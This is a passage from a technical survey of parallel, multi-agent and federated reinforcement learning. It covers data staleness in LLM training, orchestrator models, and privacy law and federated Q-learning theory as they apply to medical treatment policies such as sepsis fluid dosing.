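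ESS = (Σw)² / (N Σw²)

Here w is each sample's importance weight and N is the number of samples. Four samples with weights of 1 have an ESS of 1. If the weights are 3, ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓, the ESS is 0.43, so the four count as fewer than two fresh samples. By this measure, PipelineRL's data was about as fresh as that of a baseline making only 8 updates per batch. Piché and colleagues expect smaller gains if responses are all the same length, or if a team has so few GPUs that all of them stay busy anyway.

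### Slower learning or a lower ceiling

Staleness could make a model learn more slowly, or it could limit how good the model ever gets. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments that separate the two, mostly training an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. They fit each run with a curve in which the share of the eventual improvement achieved after C GPU-hours is

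1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half its total improvement, b sets how steeply the curve rises, and a separate parameter sets the ceiling. For the recommended recipe, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and b was 1.92, so training for four times C_mid gives 93 per cent of the improvement. In one run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicted the rest well.

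They found that streaming generation in the style of PipelineRL learned faster than alternating between generating a large batch and making several updates. Staleness limits of 4 and 8 updates worked equally well, and they chose 8. The paper is inconsistent about the performance ceiling. The main text says the two designs reach a similar one, while an appendix says the choice changes it. When they switched only this part of the finished recipe, the ceilings were within 0.02 of each other, about as close as repeated runs of the same recipe, which suggests that the choice affects learning speed rather than the ceiling.

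A numerical mismatch between workers and learner mattered more. They use different software, which can give slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights. Calculating the last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. In the final version, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one. Teams should rule out this mismatch before blaming staleness for poor results.

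### INTELLECT-2: spread around the world, but not federated

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the help of volunteers' machines in many places. Each machine downloads the current weights, writes responses to maths and coding problems, and uploads the complete responses. A trusted central cluster does all the training. This is geographically distributed parallel learning rather than federated learning, because the raw trajectories leave the machines, although it resembles federated learning in that the machines belong to different people and communicate over the internet. The problems come from the project's own public dataset, so the volunteers have no private experience to protect.

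Sending text also takes much less bandwidth than sending model updates. The 4,096 responses used in each round would total about 160 MB, even at 10,000 tokens each and 4 bytes per token. The weights take up 62 GB, and an uncompressed update from a single client would be about as large. Sending trajectories is therefore the obvious choice for language models, unless the trajectories are private.

The central cluster can also check the volunteers' work. A volunteer might run a smaller model to save money, or stop responses early. So each machine records a compact fingerprint of the network's internal calculations while generating a response, and a validator recalculates them with the correct weights. The validator can do this up to 100 times faster than the original generation because it already has the finished text. The system also assigns the problems, so that volunteers can't pick easy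 ones. A federated server never receives the responses, so it can't use these checks.

Sending weights to distant machines adds staleness. New weights took 14 minutes on average to reach the volunteers. In a run with short responses, collecting enough verified responses took another 22 minutes, so a full batch arrived 36 minutes after the learner finished a version. The learner started a new round every 22 minutes, so it was two versions ahead by the time it could use the batch. Each round contained eight updates, so a lag of two versions meant at least 16 updates, twice the limit that Khatri and colleagues chose. Staleness figures from different systems are comparable only if they use the same unit, such as rounds or updates.

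In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, lags of up to four rounds gave the same reward curve as synchronous training. The large model scored only slightly higher than its starting model, 78.8 against 76.6 on AIME 2024 and 67.8 against 66.1 on a coding test, and it was slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues point out that the starting model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Without a synchronous run of the same size, it is impossible to tell from the scores whether the delay did any harm.

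### One model directing frozen helpers

Some models learn to divide a task among helper models. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls its method for training such a model "parallel-agent reinforcement learning". "Parallel" means that the helpers work on parts of one task at the same time, not on separate copies of it. The main model, called the orchestrator, decides when to create helpers and what to ask them to do. *Kimi K2.5* reports that the orchestrator can direct up to 100 helpers.

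The orchestrator's requests determine what its helpers work on, and their answers determine what it reads next, but only the orchestrator learns. The helpers are fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their answers as observations, like the results of a web search. They are part of the orchestrator's environment, as in the induced MDP of Yorulmaz and colleagues, and single-agent methods apply because the helpers don't change. The one exception is that Kimi Team start with small helpers and later replace them with larger ones, which changes the environment at that point.

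The helpers stay frozen because it is hard to tell how much each one contributed to a result. Some may do poorly even when the final answer is correct, or well even when it is wrong. The orchestrator gets a reward for the final result, plus two temporary bonuses that shrink to zero during training. One bonus is for creating helpers, because the orchestrator otherwise tends to end up doing everything itself. The other is for subtasks that helpers complete, which stops the orchestrator from creating helpers for no purpose.

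Kimi Team also limit the number of "critical steps", which include only the slowest helper's steps from each group. If three helpers take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the group counts as 40, but if the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, the group counts as 20. On broad search tasks, the system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its score rose from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent. Because the comparison was with a single agent, it shows that delegation helped, but not that frozen helpers are better than helpers that learn.

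Other systems do the reverse and train a helper for a frozen main model, so again only one policy is learning. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes search helpers that earn a reward when the main model answers correctly using the documents they found.

### Several models learning together

*NeuroMAS* (2026) trains several policies at once. The policies pass text to one another, and the last one produces the answer. They share a frozen base model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights. All the policies receive the same final reward, and training updates each adapter using the probability of its own policy's text. This is a fully cooperative multi-agent problem, like the doorway example.

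Training a planner and a solver together raises the difficulty that Kimi Team avoided. If the solver makes a mistake in carrying out a good plan, the low reward makes the good plan less likely as well as the mistake. Good plans still earn higher rewards on average, but the signal is noisy, and the value of a plan changes as the solver learns. Some methods try to estimate each model's contribution, for example by comparing the result with what would have happened without that model. *Avalon-M1* (2026) makes no such estimate and trains every agent on one collective advantage. It cites a 2025 study by Park and colleagues, in which language models trained together collaborated better than models trained separately.

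Such training doesn't require separate weights. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Multi-Agent Evolve, in which one model learns to propose problems, solve them and judge the solutions. The roles are coupled because the proposer's question becomes the solver's starting state. The heroes in OpenAI Five were also coupled despite sharing a network. Most such systems fix in advance which agents communicate with each other. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (2026) argues that this leaves the models unprepared for tasks that need a different arrangement.

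Joint training also makes stale data harder to use, because a full correction multiplies the importance weights of all the models. If five models each have a weight of 1.5 for their parts of an exchange, the whole exchange has a weight of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. A staleness limit that works for one model may therefore be too loose for five that learn together.

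## When experience cannot be pooled: the case for federated training

INTELLECT-2 could collect every response from its volunteers' machines because the problems were public. A hospital's trajectories are patient records, which the hospital may not be allowed to share.

### What a trajectory reveals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In intensive care, doctors measure a sepsis patient's condition every few hours and decide how much fluid to give. An invented record of the first 20 hours might look like this:

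| Hours since admission | Temperature (°C) | Systolic blood pressure | Lactate (mmol/L) | Fluid over the next 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.1 | 84 | 4.6 | High |
| 4 | 38.8 | 91 | 3.9 | High |
| 8 | 38.4 | 97 | 3.1 | Medium |
| 12 | 38.5 | 95 | 3.3 | Medium |
| 16 | 37.9 | 104 | 2.4 | Low |

The measurements are the states and the fluid doses are the actions. The reward could be based on the level of lactate in the blood, which tends to fall as the patient recovers.

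The record has no name on it, but few other patients will have the same sequence. Suppose each row could show only ten patterns, all equally common and independent of the row before. Five rows could then form 100,000 sequences, and about 78 per cent of the patients in a database of 25,000 would have a unique one. Real rows depend on one another, which lowers that share, but real records also hold far more detail. *Privacy-first health research with federated learning* reports 4,579 kinds of charted observation and 380 laboratory measurements in MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital.

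A record can be unique without identifying anyone. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy*, use "pseudo-reidentification" for finding a pattern that singles out one person before anyone has linked it to an identity. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* warns against confusing this with identifying the person. An insurer that sees a blood-sugar result for a woman born in 1963 needs information from elsewhere to find out which of its customers she is.

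That information may be easy to get for a hospital stay, since a relative knows the day of admission and an insurer has the itemised bill. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) found that a few facts, such as a year of birth and the dates of childbirth, made many patients unique in a set of de-identified records, and that public information was enough to name some of them. Anyone who matches one part of a trajectory also learns the rest, including the treatments and the outcome.

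Some signals can identify people almost like fingerprints do. Hallaj and colleagues list nine studies that recognised people from heart recordings with 91 to 100 per cent accuracy. Six of the nine used a database called ECG-ID, which covers only 90 people, and identifying one person among 90 is much easier than among a million.

A phone that learns when to show notifications records where its owner is, what they are doing and how they respond. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* describes a map of one researcher's movements over a week, which showed where he lived and worked. A car's trajectories contain the same kind of information, since many trips start or end at home. Its cameras also record pedestrians and other drivers, who never agreed to take part.

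### Four conditions

The case for federated training is strong when all of these hold:

1. A single client has too little experience to learn a good policy alone.
2. The law, a contract or the people concerned rule out pooling.
3. The clients' problems are alike enough for each to learn from the others.
4. No adequate simulator or shareable dataset exists.

How much a client could gain from joining a federation depends on its share of the data, because the typical error of an estimate falls with the square root of the number of records. Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, study two federations. In the first, the clients are 49 US hospitals, and the largest has 5.5 per cent of the hospital stays. If all the patients were alike, joining could cut even that hospital's error to about 23 per cent (√0.055) of what it would be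 alone. In the second, the clients are 12 care units of one hospital, and the emergency department has 78.7 per cent of the stays. On the same assumption, joining could cut the department's error only to about 89 per cent (√0.787) of what it would be alone, while the smaller units could gain much more.

Patients are not all alike, though, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, derive a formula for what the differences cost. Suppose d₀ of the features that affect the outcome have the same effect everywhere, and d₁ have an effect that differs from hospital to hospital. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most proportional to

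√(d₀/N + d₁/n)

where N is the number of patients in all the hospitals and n is the number in the hospital that will use the policy. With ten hospitals of equal size, the bound falls to 32 per cent of its single-hospital value if every effect is shared, but only to 74 per cent if half of them are. If none are shared, joining gains nothing.

The fourth condition fails for many robots. A team with an accurate simulator can generate its own experience and use parallel learning. Patients are harder to simulate. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MedGym, a set of simulated patients for training and testing treatment policies. Such simulators are useful for comparing algorithms, but a policy that works on them may fail on real patients if the simulator models a drug's effect incorrectly. The survey *Federated Reinforcement Learning* suggests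 that federated training could help with this problem by combining what clients learn in simulated and real environments.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Article 9 prohibits the processing of health data, with exceptions that include explicit consent, medical care, and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. Article 89 requires researchers to use data that no longer identifies anyone if they can achieve their purpose with it.

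The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data. Replacing names with codes is not enough to make data anonymous, and Hallaj and colleagues describe such pseudonymised data as still personal. In September 2025, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case under the parallel rules for EU institutions that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone.

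In the United States, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to health-care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It gives a hospital several ways to share records for research:

- It can obtain each patient's written authorisation, or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board.
- It can share a "limited dataset", which leaves out names and other direct identifiers but may keep dates and postcodes, if the recipient signs a data use agreement.
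- It can de-identify the records, after which the rule no longer applies. Either an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small, or the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and knows of no way to identify anyone from what is left. The 18 include every date more precise than a year.

HIPAA also has a "minimum necessary" standard for most uses and disclosures.

Neither law mentions federated learning, so a hospital can't claim that the law requires it. Hospitals can often pool records lawfully, especially in the US. Data minimisation favours federation if it produces an equally good policy, because fewer people then hold the records. If the federated policy is clearly worse, a hospital has a better argument that pooling is necessary for the purpose.

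Federated training also needs a legal basis, because training on a hospital's own computers is still processing of health data. The updates may count as personal data too, if someone could extract information about patients from them. A project team that says it cannot pool its records should therefore name the rule, contract or objection that prevents pooling.

### When an alternative is enough

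**De-identified pooled records** are enough to train a policy if they keep the information it needs and the hospitals are allowed to share them. A sepsis policy needs the number of hours since admission, but not the date. MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, covers 546,028 adult hospital stays, and the eICU database has intensive-care records from 208 US hospitals. Researchers can get both by completing a credentialing process and signing a data use agreement. Much of the research on federated medicine uses these two databases, so the researchers already have the pooled data. *Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability* (2025) states that the full eICU dataset is available and that it analyses four hospitals separately to preserve the federated setting.

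Estimates of the remaining risk vary with the data and with assumptions about what an attacker already knows. For a hospital database in South Korea, *Proposal and Assessment of a De-Identification Strategy to Enhance Anonymity* rated 11.3 per cent of records in the riskiest table as re-identifiable, but put the success rate of an attack at 0.03 per cent. *Health Data in an Open World* found that blurring the data makes identification only gradually harder and makes the data substantially less useful. Sharing data across borders can also be difficult, even with names removed, as *Targeted Data Fusion for Region-Specific Survival Effects* (2025) notes.

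Pooling also helps if it lets researchers recognise a patient who visited two hospitals. *Privacy-preserving causal mediation analysis using distributed electronic health record networks* (2026) points out that federated analyses usually can't do this, because the hospitals don't share identifiers. In reinforcement learning, the data from a patient who moves from one hospital to another would be split into two trajectories, and the first would stop before the outcome.

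**A secure research environment** keeps the records in one protected place, where outside researchers run their code and take out only results that someone has checked. This is enough if every hospital trusts the same custodian and is allowed to send it the records. It also makes the work easier, because researchers can use ordinary algorithms and look at the data when something goes wrong. The EU's regulation on a European Health Data Space, in force since 2025, makes such environments the standard way to reuse health records for research, with most of the rules due to apply from 2029. The case for federation is then strongest where records are not allowed to leave the hospital or the country.

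**Synthetic data** comes from a model that has learned to imitate real records. It is good enough for writing and testing code. Training a treatment policy on it is riskier, because the policy will favour any action that looks better in the synthetic data than it really is. The model may also reproduce the records of rare patients almost exactly. And if no hospital has enough records to train the model alone, the hospitals must still pool their data or use federated training to build it.

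**Training alone** is enough for a client with plenty of data, like the emergency department above, or one whose patients are unlike everyone else's. A small hospital can also start from a policy trained on a public dataset and adjust it on its own records. A project should test training alone as a baseline before building a federation, since this requires no agreement with anyone.

### Bandwidth and commercial secrecy

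Even when privacy is not a concern, some clients have too much data to send. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives limited bandwidth and unequal computing power as reasons for federated reinforcement learning. A car that saves ten uncompressed 256 × 256 colour images per second produces about 7 GB in an hour, roughly a thousand times as much as the 6.4 MB update in the earlier example.

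The raw sepsis records, by contrast, are smaller than one update. A trajectory with seven numbers for each of five steps takes 140 bytes, so 25,000 trajectories take 3.5 MB. Hospitals with records like these can't justify federation by bandwidth. Where bandwidth is the only reason to federate, clients can also upload a sample of their raw trajectories, which makes faults much easier to find.

Companies may want to hide their trajectories from competitors. *Federated Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of banks that train a model to detect attacks. Each bank keeps the records of attacks on its own systems and shares only model parameters. De-identification would not help much, because the banks want to hide how they were attacked rather than who their customers are. A secure environment might help if the banks could agree on someone to run it. Participants also have to consider what the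 finished model reveals. A factory that contributes a better way of running its machines gives that method to every competitor in the federation, even if it never shares its records.

### Evidence from medical prediction

Most federated studies of medical records train models to predict an outcome, not to choose a treatment. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 20 institutes trained a model together to predict how much oxygen patients would need. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* reports an average AUC above 0.92, 16 per cent higher than that of the institutes' own models. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* (2026) describes a method that estimated the risk of death from COVID-19 across 274 hospitals in four countries.

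The COVID-19 institutes exchanged no data, so they had no pooled model for comparison. A study can make that comparison only if it has access to all the records. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* used data on 22,234 people with HIV from six sites in five countries. On four prediction tasks, federated training came close to pooled training and did much better than training at single sites. The gains varied with a site's size and how much the sites differed, and further training on a site's own data often helped.

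Tertulino and colleagues simulated their two federations on one machine. Across the 49 hospitals, the best federated method predicted deaths in hospital as well as pooled training did, with an AUC of 0.819 compared with 0.818. Across the 12 care units, it reached 0.886, compared with 0.888 for pooled training.

They also found that splitting one hospital into its care units is a poor way to simulate separate hospitals. Death rates ranged from 0.3 to 20.3 per cent across the care units, but only from 5.3 to 17.5 per cent across the hospitals. With federated averaging on the care units, the last round's model had an AUC 0.084 lower than the best round's. On the hospitals, the difference was negligible.

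In the same study, adding counts of diagnosis and procedure codes raised the AUC by 0.038, twice the largest difference between federated methods. But hospitals assign those codes at discharge, so a treatment policy that used them would depend on information that doctors don't have when they choose the treatment.

### A federated treatment policy for sepsis

Zhou and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning to train a policy for giving fluids. They trained it on 25,568 trajectories from nine care units in MIMIC-IV, and each trajectory had five four-hour steps. The state included weight, temperature, blood pressure, haemoglobin, potassium, the size of the unit and whether it was an intensive-care unit. The policy chose among three doses of fluid, and the reward was higher when lactate was lower.

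The algorithm works in three steps:

1. Each unit learns a policy and a value function from its own records.
2. Each unit sends summary statistics to the others, once. These are totals from which another unit can compute a regression without seeing individual patients.
3. Each unit combines the totals with its own records and computes a new policy.

Both policies are pessimistic, meaning that the algorithm subtracts a penalty from each action's estimated value, and the penalty is larger when fewer patients received that action. Suppose a high dose has an estimated value of 0.8 from 10 patients, and a medium dose has 0.7 from 1,000. If the penalties are 0.3 and 0.03, the medium dose scores higher, at 0.67 to 0.5. Nine such units together have 90 and 9,000 patients, so the penalties shrink to 0.1 and 0.01. If the estimates stay the same, the high dose now scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.69. Sharing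 can thus change the recommended treatment even when the units' records agree.

It also lets the units learn how unit size affects outcomes, which no unit could learn alone because its size never changes in its own records. Zhou and colleagues found better outcomes in larger units for the same treatment, and suggest staffing and expertise as possible reasons. But with nine units they had only nine sizes to compare, and any other difference between large and small units could produce the same pattern.

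The researchers trained on half of each unit's records and tested on the other half. The federated policy had a significantly higher estimated value than policies trained at single units, including versions that chose each action by a vote among the single-unit policies. The results appear in a chart without exact figures. The sepsis comparison did not include a pooled policy, although the researchers had all the data. Their claim that federation does about as well as pooling rests on a proof, which covers the effects that are the same at every site.

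The nine clients were care units in one Boston hospital, so the study doesn't show how the method would work across institutions with different laboratories, record systems and habits. It remains the usual example, and *Beyond Easy Clients*, from November 2026, cites it as the application of federated reinforcement learning to health care.

Newer work has added little evidence from patients. *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (2025) simulated its hospitals on a computing cluster. Its main score combines measures of privacy with how much the hospitals' policies differ. Larger differences raise the score, so a high score is little evidence of how well the robot operates. *FORLER* (2026) proposes a new federated offline method and uses pooled training as an upper bound, but tests the method on simulated robots. Liang and colleagues mention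 sepsis as a motivation, but their algorithm learns by trying out policies, which is hard to justify with sepsis patients.

### Why past records are a weak test

A prediction of whether a patient will die is easy to check against the record, but the record doesn't show what would have happened under a different treatment. To estimate the value of a new policy, Zhou and colleagues reweighted past trajectories with importance weights, as a learner does with stale data. If the policy always picks one dose, a trajectory counts only until the doctors picked a different one.

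If the doctors chose each of the three doses a third of the time, only one trajectory in 3⁵ = 243 would match the policy at all five steps. Of the 12,784 trajectories in the test half, about 53 would remain by the last step, or six per care unit. Doctors don't choose at random, so a policy close to normal practice matches many more trajectories, and the estimate is least reliable for policies that would change treatment the most.

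Doctors also act on things the record leaves out. If they give more fluid to patients who look worse, and the data doesn't show how the patients looked, fluid will seem more harmful than it is. Adding data from hospitals where doctors do the same would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

The choice of reward also matters. Lactate is easier to track than survival, but a policy that lowers lactate doesn't necessarily save more lives. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) call evaluation a severe challenge for this line of research. They build a reward from several causes of death and indicators in treatment guidelines.

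Even the length of a time step can change the result. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) got the best overall performance and stability with steps of one or two hours, rather than the conventional four hours that Zhou and colleagues used. But shorter steps mean more decisions per patient, so fewer records match a given policy throughout. With 20 hourly choices among three equally common doses, only about one trajectory in 3.5 billion would match a fixed policy at every step.

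## Running federated training: what to send, and how often

The nine care units in Zhou and colleagues' sepsis study exchanged statistics only once, because their records were already complete. Robots and other clients that are still collecting experience must exchange updates repeatedly, since every new policy produces new trajectories. What they send, and how often, affects how much bandwidth they need and how much they learn from one another.

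### One round

Suppose ten companies each run a delivery robot in their own building, and none will share its recordings. Each training round follows the pattern of federated averaging. The server sends out the current policy, each company runs it and computes one or more updates from the resulting trajectories, and the server combines the updates.

The clients can also send their updates directly to one another, without a server. *Federated Reinforcement Learning* suggests this for the banks that want to detect attacks together, because they don't need a central authority that way. But direct exchange takes more messages. With ten clients, a server handles 10 uploads and 10 downloads per round, while a full exchange among the clients takes 90 messages.

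### Horizontal and vertical federation

This kind of round suits horizontal federation, in which the clients face the same kind of problem but have different experience of it. In vertical federation, the participants have different views of the same situation. The names come from ways of splitting a table of data. Two hospitals that take the same measurements from different patients each hold some of the rows (horizontal), while two that treat the same patients but record different things, such as heart and brain activity, each hold some of the columns (vertical).

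*Federated Reinforcement Learning* gives a small power grid as an example of the vertical kind. Each household knows its own consumption and the charge in its battery. The power company knows the households' total consumption, and a solar company knows how much its panels generate. The households decide when to use electricity, and the power company decides how much to run its diesel generators. The solar company doesn't want other companies to see its data, and the households want to keep their consumption private.

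Each participant sends intermediate results computed from its own observations, because averaging policies with different inputs and actions would make no sense. In the version that Cheruiyot and colleagues describe, each participant has an encoder, a network that turns the participant's observation into a short list of numbers. Another network combines the lists and estimates the value of the whole situation. The participants also have to match their records so that all the lists describe the same moment.

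Zhuo, Feng and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind in *Federated Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a heart hospital and a brain hospital have recordings of the same patient, matched by an ID. If only the heart hospital knows the rewards, the brain hospital can't learn a policy alone. Each hospital trains its own Q-network, adds random noise to the network's output and sends the noisy output to the other. A small shared network combines the two outputs into a final estimate. The heart hospital also sends the training targets, which the brain hospital can't compute without rewards. After training, the hospitals must still exchange outputs for every decision, whereas a client in horizontal federation can use the finished policy on its own.

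Zhuo and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots trying to meet in a maze. One robot saw the 3 × 3 squares around it and the other saw 5 × 5. These are the results for the largest mazes:

| Training | Success rate | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One robot's observations only | 71% | −286 |
| Federated | 78% or 82% | −227 or −190 |
| Pooled observations | 80% | −53 |

The two federated results are for tests with and without the added noise, but the paper is inconsistent about which is which. Federation succeeded about as often as pooling, but its average reward was much lower, so the federated robots probably took longer routes or hit more obstacles before they met.

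Vertical federation is closer to multi-agent learning because one participant's actions can affect another's problem. In the maze, each robot's moves change its distance from the other, and therefore the reward. Similarly, a household that switches on a heater changes the demand the power company has to meet. *Federated Reinforcement Learning* calls the two fields very closely related, but points out that a participant in vertical federation may have no actions or rewards of its own. If only the power company made decisions, it would have a single-agent problem in which other people held some of the observations.

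Horizontal federation is closer to parallel learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey about mobile networks, notes that it corresponds to collecting experience in parallel when all clients have the same transition probabilities and rewards. The methods in the rest of this section are horizontal.

### Gradients or parameters

In the simplest approach, every client sends a gradient after each batch of trajectories. As with parallel workers, this works as well as pooling the trajectories, but every update needs an exchange. For the 1.6-million-parameter network in the earlier example, each client would upload 6.4 GB over 1,000 updates.

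Clients can instead make several updates locally and then send their parameters, as in federated averaging. Exchanging parameters after every 20 updates reduces the upload to 320 MB.

If the clients exchange parameters after every update, the result is the same as exchanging gradients. Suppose two clients start from θ = 0 with a step size of 1 and compute gradients of 0.45 and 0.15. Averaging the gradients moves θ to 0.30, and so does averaging the clients' new parameters. The results differ once clients make two or more local updates between exchanges, because from the second update each client computes its gradient at its own parameters, from trajectories its own policy produced. The clients' parameters drift apart, and averaging them later doesn't always correct for this.

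### Drift between two clients

Suppose two robots use Q-learning in identical buildings. A hallway leads to a fork, and each branch ends at a charging dock half the time and at a dead end otherwise. Reaching a dock earns a reward of 1, so each branch is worth 0.5. With γ = 0.9, walking down the hallway is worth 0.45.

Each robot tries both branches once, with a step size of 1. Robot 1 finds a dock on the left only, and robot 2 finds one on the right only. They then update their estimates for the hallway, either after averaging or before:

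| Estimate | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Average | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left branch | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right branch | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hallway, averaging the branches first | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Hallway, averaging only at the end | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

In the last row, each robot assumes it will take the branch it rates highest, which it values at 1. The robots disagree about which branch that is, but they all overestimate the hallway's value by the same amount, so averaging can't correct the error.

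More robots wouldn't help if they average only at the end. After trying each branch once, a robot gives the better-looking one an estimate of 0.75 on average. A hundred robots that average only at the end will value the hallway at about 0.68, and so will ten thousand. If a hundred robots average their branch estimates first, they will value it at about 0.48.

Q-learning is prone to this overestimation because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates. Salgia and Chi (2024) explain in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning* that local updates create the bias, and that averaging soon enough reduces it by reducing the noise.

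Late averaging does no harm if the robots only evaluate a fixed policy, such as always turning left. Robot 1 would then value the hallway at 0.9 and robot 2 at 0, and the average would be correct. Salgia and Chi cite studies showing that one exchange is enough for a linear speed-up in that case.

### A guarantee for federated Q-learning

Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, calculate how much less experience clients need when they average their Q-learning estimates. Their main algorithm is federated synchronous Q-learning, where "synchronous" means that each client updates every action in every state at each step. This requires a simulator that can start from any state. All K clients have the same MDP, with rewards between 0 and 1, and each keeps its own table of estimates, Qₖ.

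At each step, every client draws a next state for each state and action, and updates its table with the ordinary Q-learning rule. After every τ steps, the server averages the tables and sends the result back to all the clients:

Qₖ(s, a) ← (1/K) Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a)

With a suitable step size η and interval τ, every entry in the final table is very likely to be within ε of its true value once each client has drawn about

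SA / (K(1 − γ)⁵ε²)

samples, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The best known guarantee for one learner using ordinary Q-learning is about

SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

The federated figure is inversely proportional to K, which is a linear speed-up, but it has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), so it is smaller only when K exceeds 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, the proven gain begins near 10 clients, and 100 clients reduce the experience each one needs by a factor of 10. For γ = 0.99, the gain begins near 100 clients.

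For a problem as small as the corridor, with three states and two actions, the formulas give these figures for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1:

| | Samples per client | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| One learner | 6 million | 6 million |
| 10 clients | 6 million | 60 million |
| 100 clients | 600,000 | 60 million |

The corridor needed only three episodes. The figures are so large because the guarantee has to cover even the hardest problems of that size, including ones where the outcome of each action is very uncertain.

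The extra factor may also overstate how many more samples federation requires. With one client there is nothing to average, so the algorithm is ordinary Q-learning, yet the federated formula still gives a sample requirement ten times that of the single-learner formula. At least in that case, the difference comes from the proof and not from the algorithm. Federation may therefore well help in practice even with fewer than ten clients.

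The theorem also limits how long clients can go without averaging:

τ ≤ 1 + (1/η) × min{(1 − γ)/(8γ), 1/K}

For γ = 0.9 and 100 clients, the minimum is 0.01. With a step size of 0.1, the clients have to average after every update. With a step size of 0.001, they can make 11 updates between averaging rounds, because the tables diverge less when the steps are smaller. A more accurate result requires smaller steps, which allow longer intervals, so the number of rounds hardly depends on the accuracy. With many clients and a small ε, it is about K/(1 − γ), or 1,000 rounds in this example.

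### When clients visit different states

A real robot can't start from an arbitrary state, so it can update only the entries for the states it visits and the actions it takes there. Woo and colleagues also analyse this case and prove that no single client has to try every action in every state, as long as the clients together do. For example, one robot can explore the left side of a building while another explores the right.

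A simple average wastes some of this experience. If one robot has tried an action 20 times since the last exchange and another has not tried it at all, an equal average gives half the weight to an estimate that contains nothing new. If only one client ever tries a certain action, equal averaging can cancel the whole speed-up.

Woo and colleagues therefore weight each client's estimate in proportion to (1 − η)⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of times the client has tried that action in that state since the last exchange. With η = 0.1, an estimate based on 20 new tries gets 8.2 times the weight of one based on none, so the experienced robot gets 89 per cent of the total weight. The clients have to send their counts along with their estimates, which doubles the size of each message. Apart from logarithmic factors and the extra samples needed at start-up, the guarantee is then as good as if one learner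 had processed all the trajectories.

### How few rounds are enough

Clients would make the best use of their experience by uploading all their raw data, but this would take a great deal of communication. At the other extreme, the robots at the fork gained nothing from averaging once at the end. Salgia and Chi show roughly how many rounds of averaging are needed before adding clients helps. They consider algorithms that alternate between local Q-learning and averaging, with γ of at least 5/6. If such an algorithm uses fewer than about 1/(1 − γ) rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, then on some problems adding clients doesn't improve its error rate at all.

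The minimum number of rounds is on the order of 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. It rises with γ because a higher γ lets an overestimate at one state affect the values of more of the states that lead to it.

Salgia and Chi also present an algorithm, Fed-DVR-Q, that comes close to this minimum. It differs from the algorithm of Woo and colleagues in three ways:

- Each client averages a large batch of samples into one accurate update and then communicates, instead of making many small, noisy updates alone. This leaves no series of local updates in which bias could build up.
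- From time to time, the clients use many samples to work out an accurate update for a fixed reference table. After that, they only have to estimate how the update for the current table differs from it. The difference is small when the tables are similar, so the estimate is less noisy.
- The clients round the numbers they send, which saves bandwidth. They round up or down at random so that the average stays correct. For example, 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7.

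Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors again, the two algorithms compare as follows. The numbers in brackets are for 100 clients and the small problem above:

| | Samples per client | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Woo and colleagues | SA / (K(1 − γ)⁵ε²) (600,000) | K/(1 − γ) (1,000) |
| Salgia and Chi | SA / (K(1 − γ)³ε²) (6,000) | 1/(1 − γ) (10) |

Part of the reduction in samples comes from the reference table rather than from federation. A single learner that uses such a table in the same way needs about 600,000 samples instead of 6 million. With 100 clients, each needs a hundredth as many samples as that single learner, and the proven gain begins with two clients.

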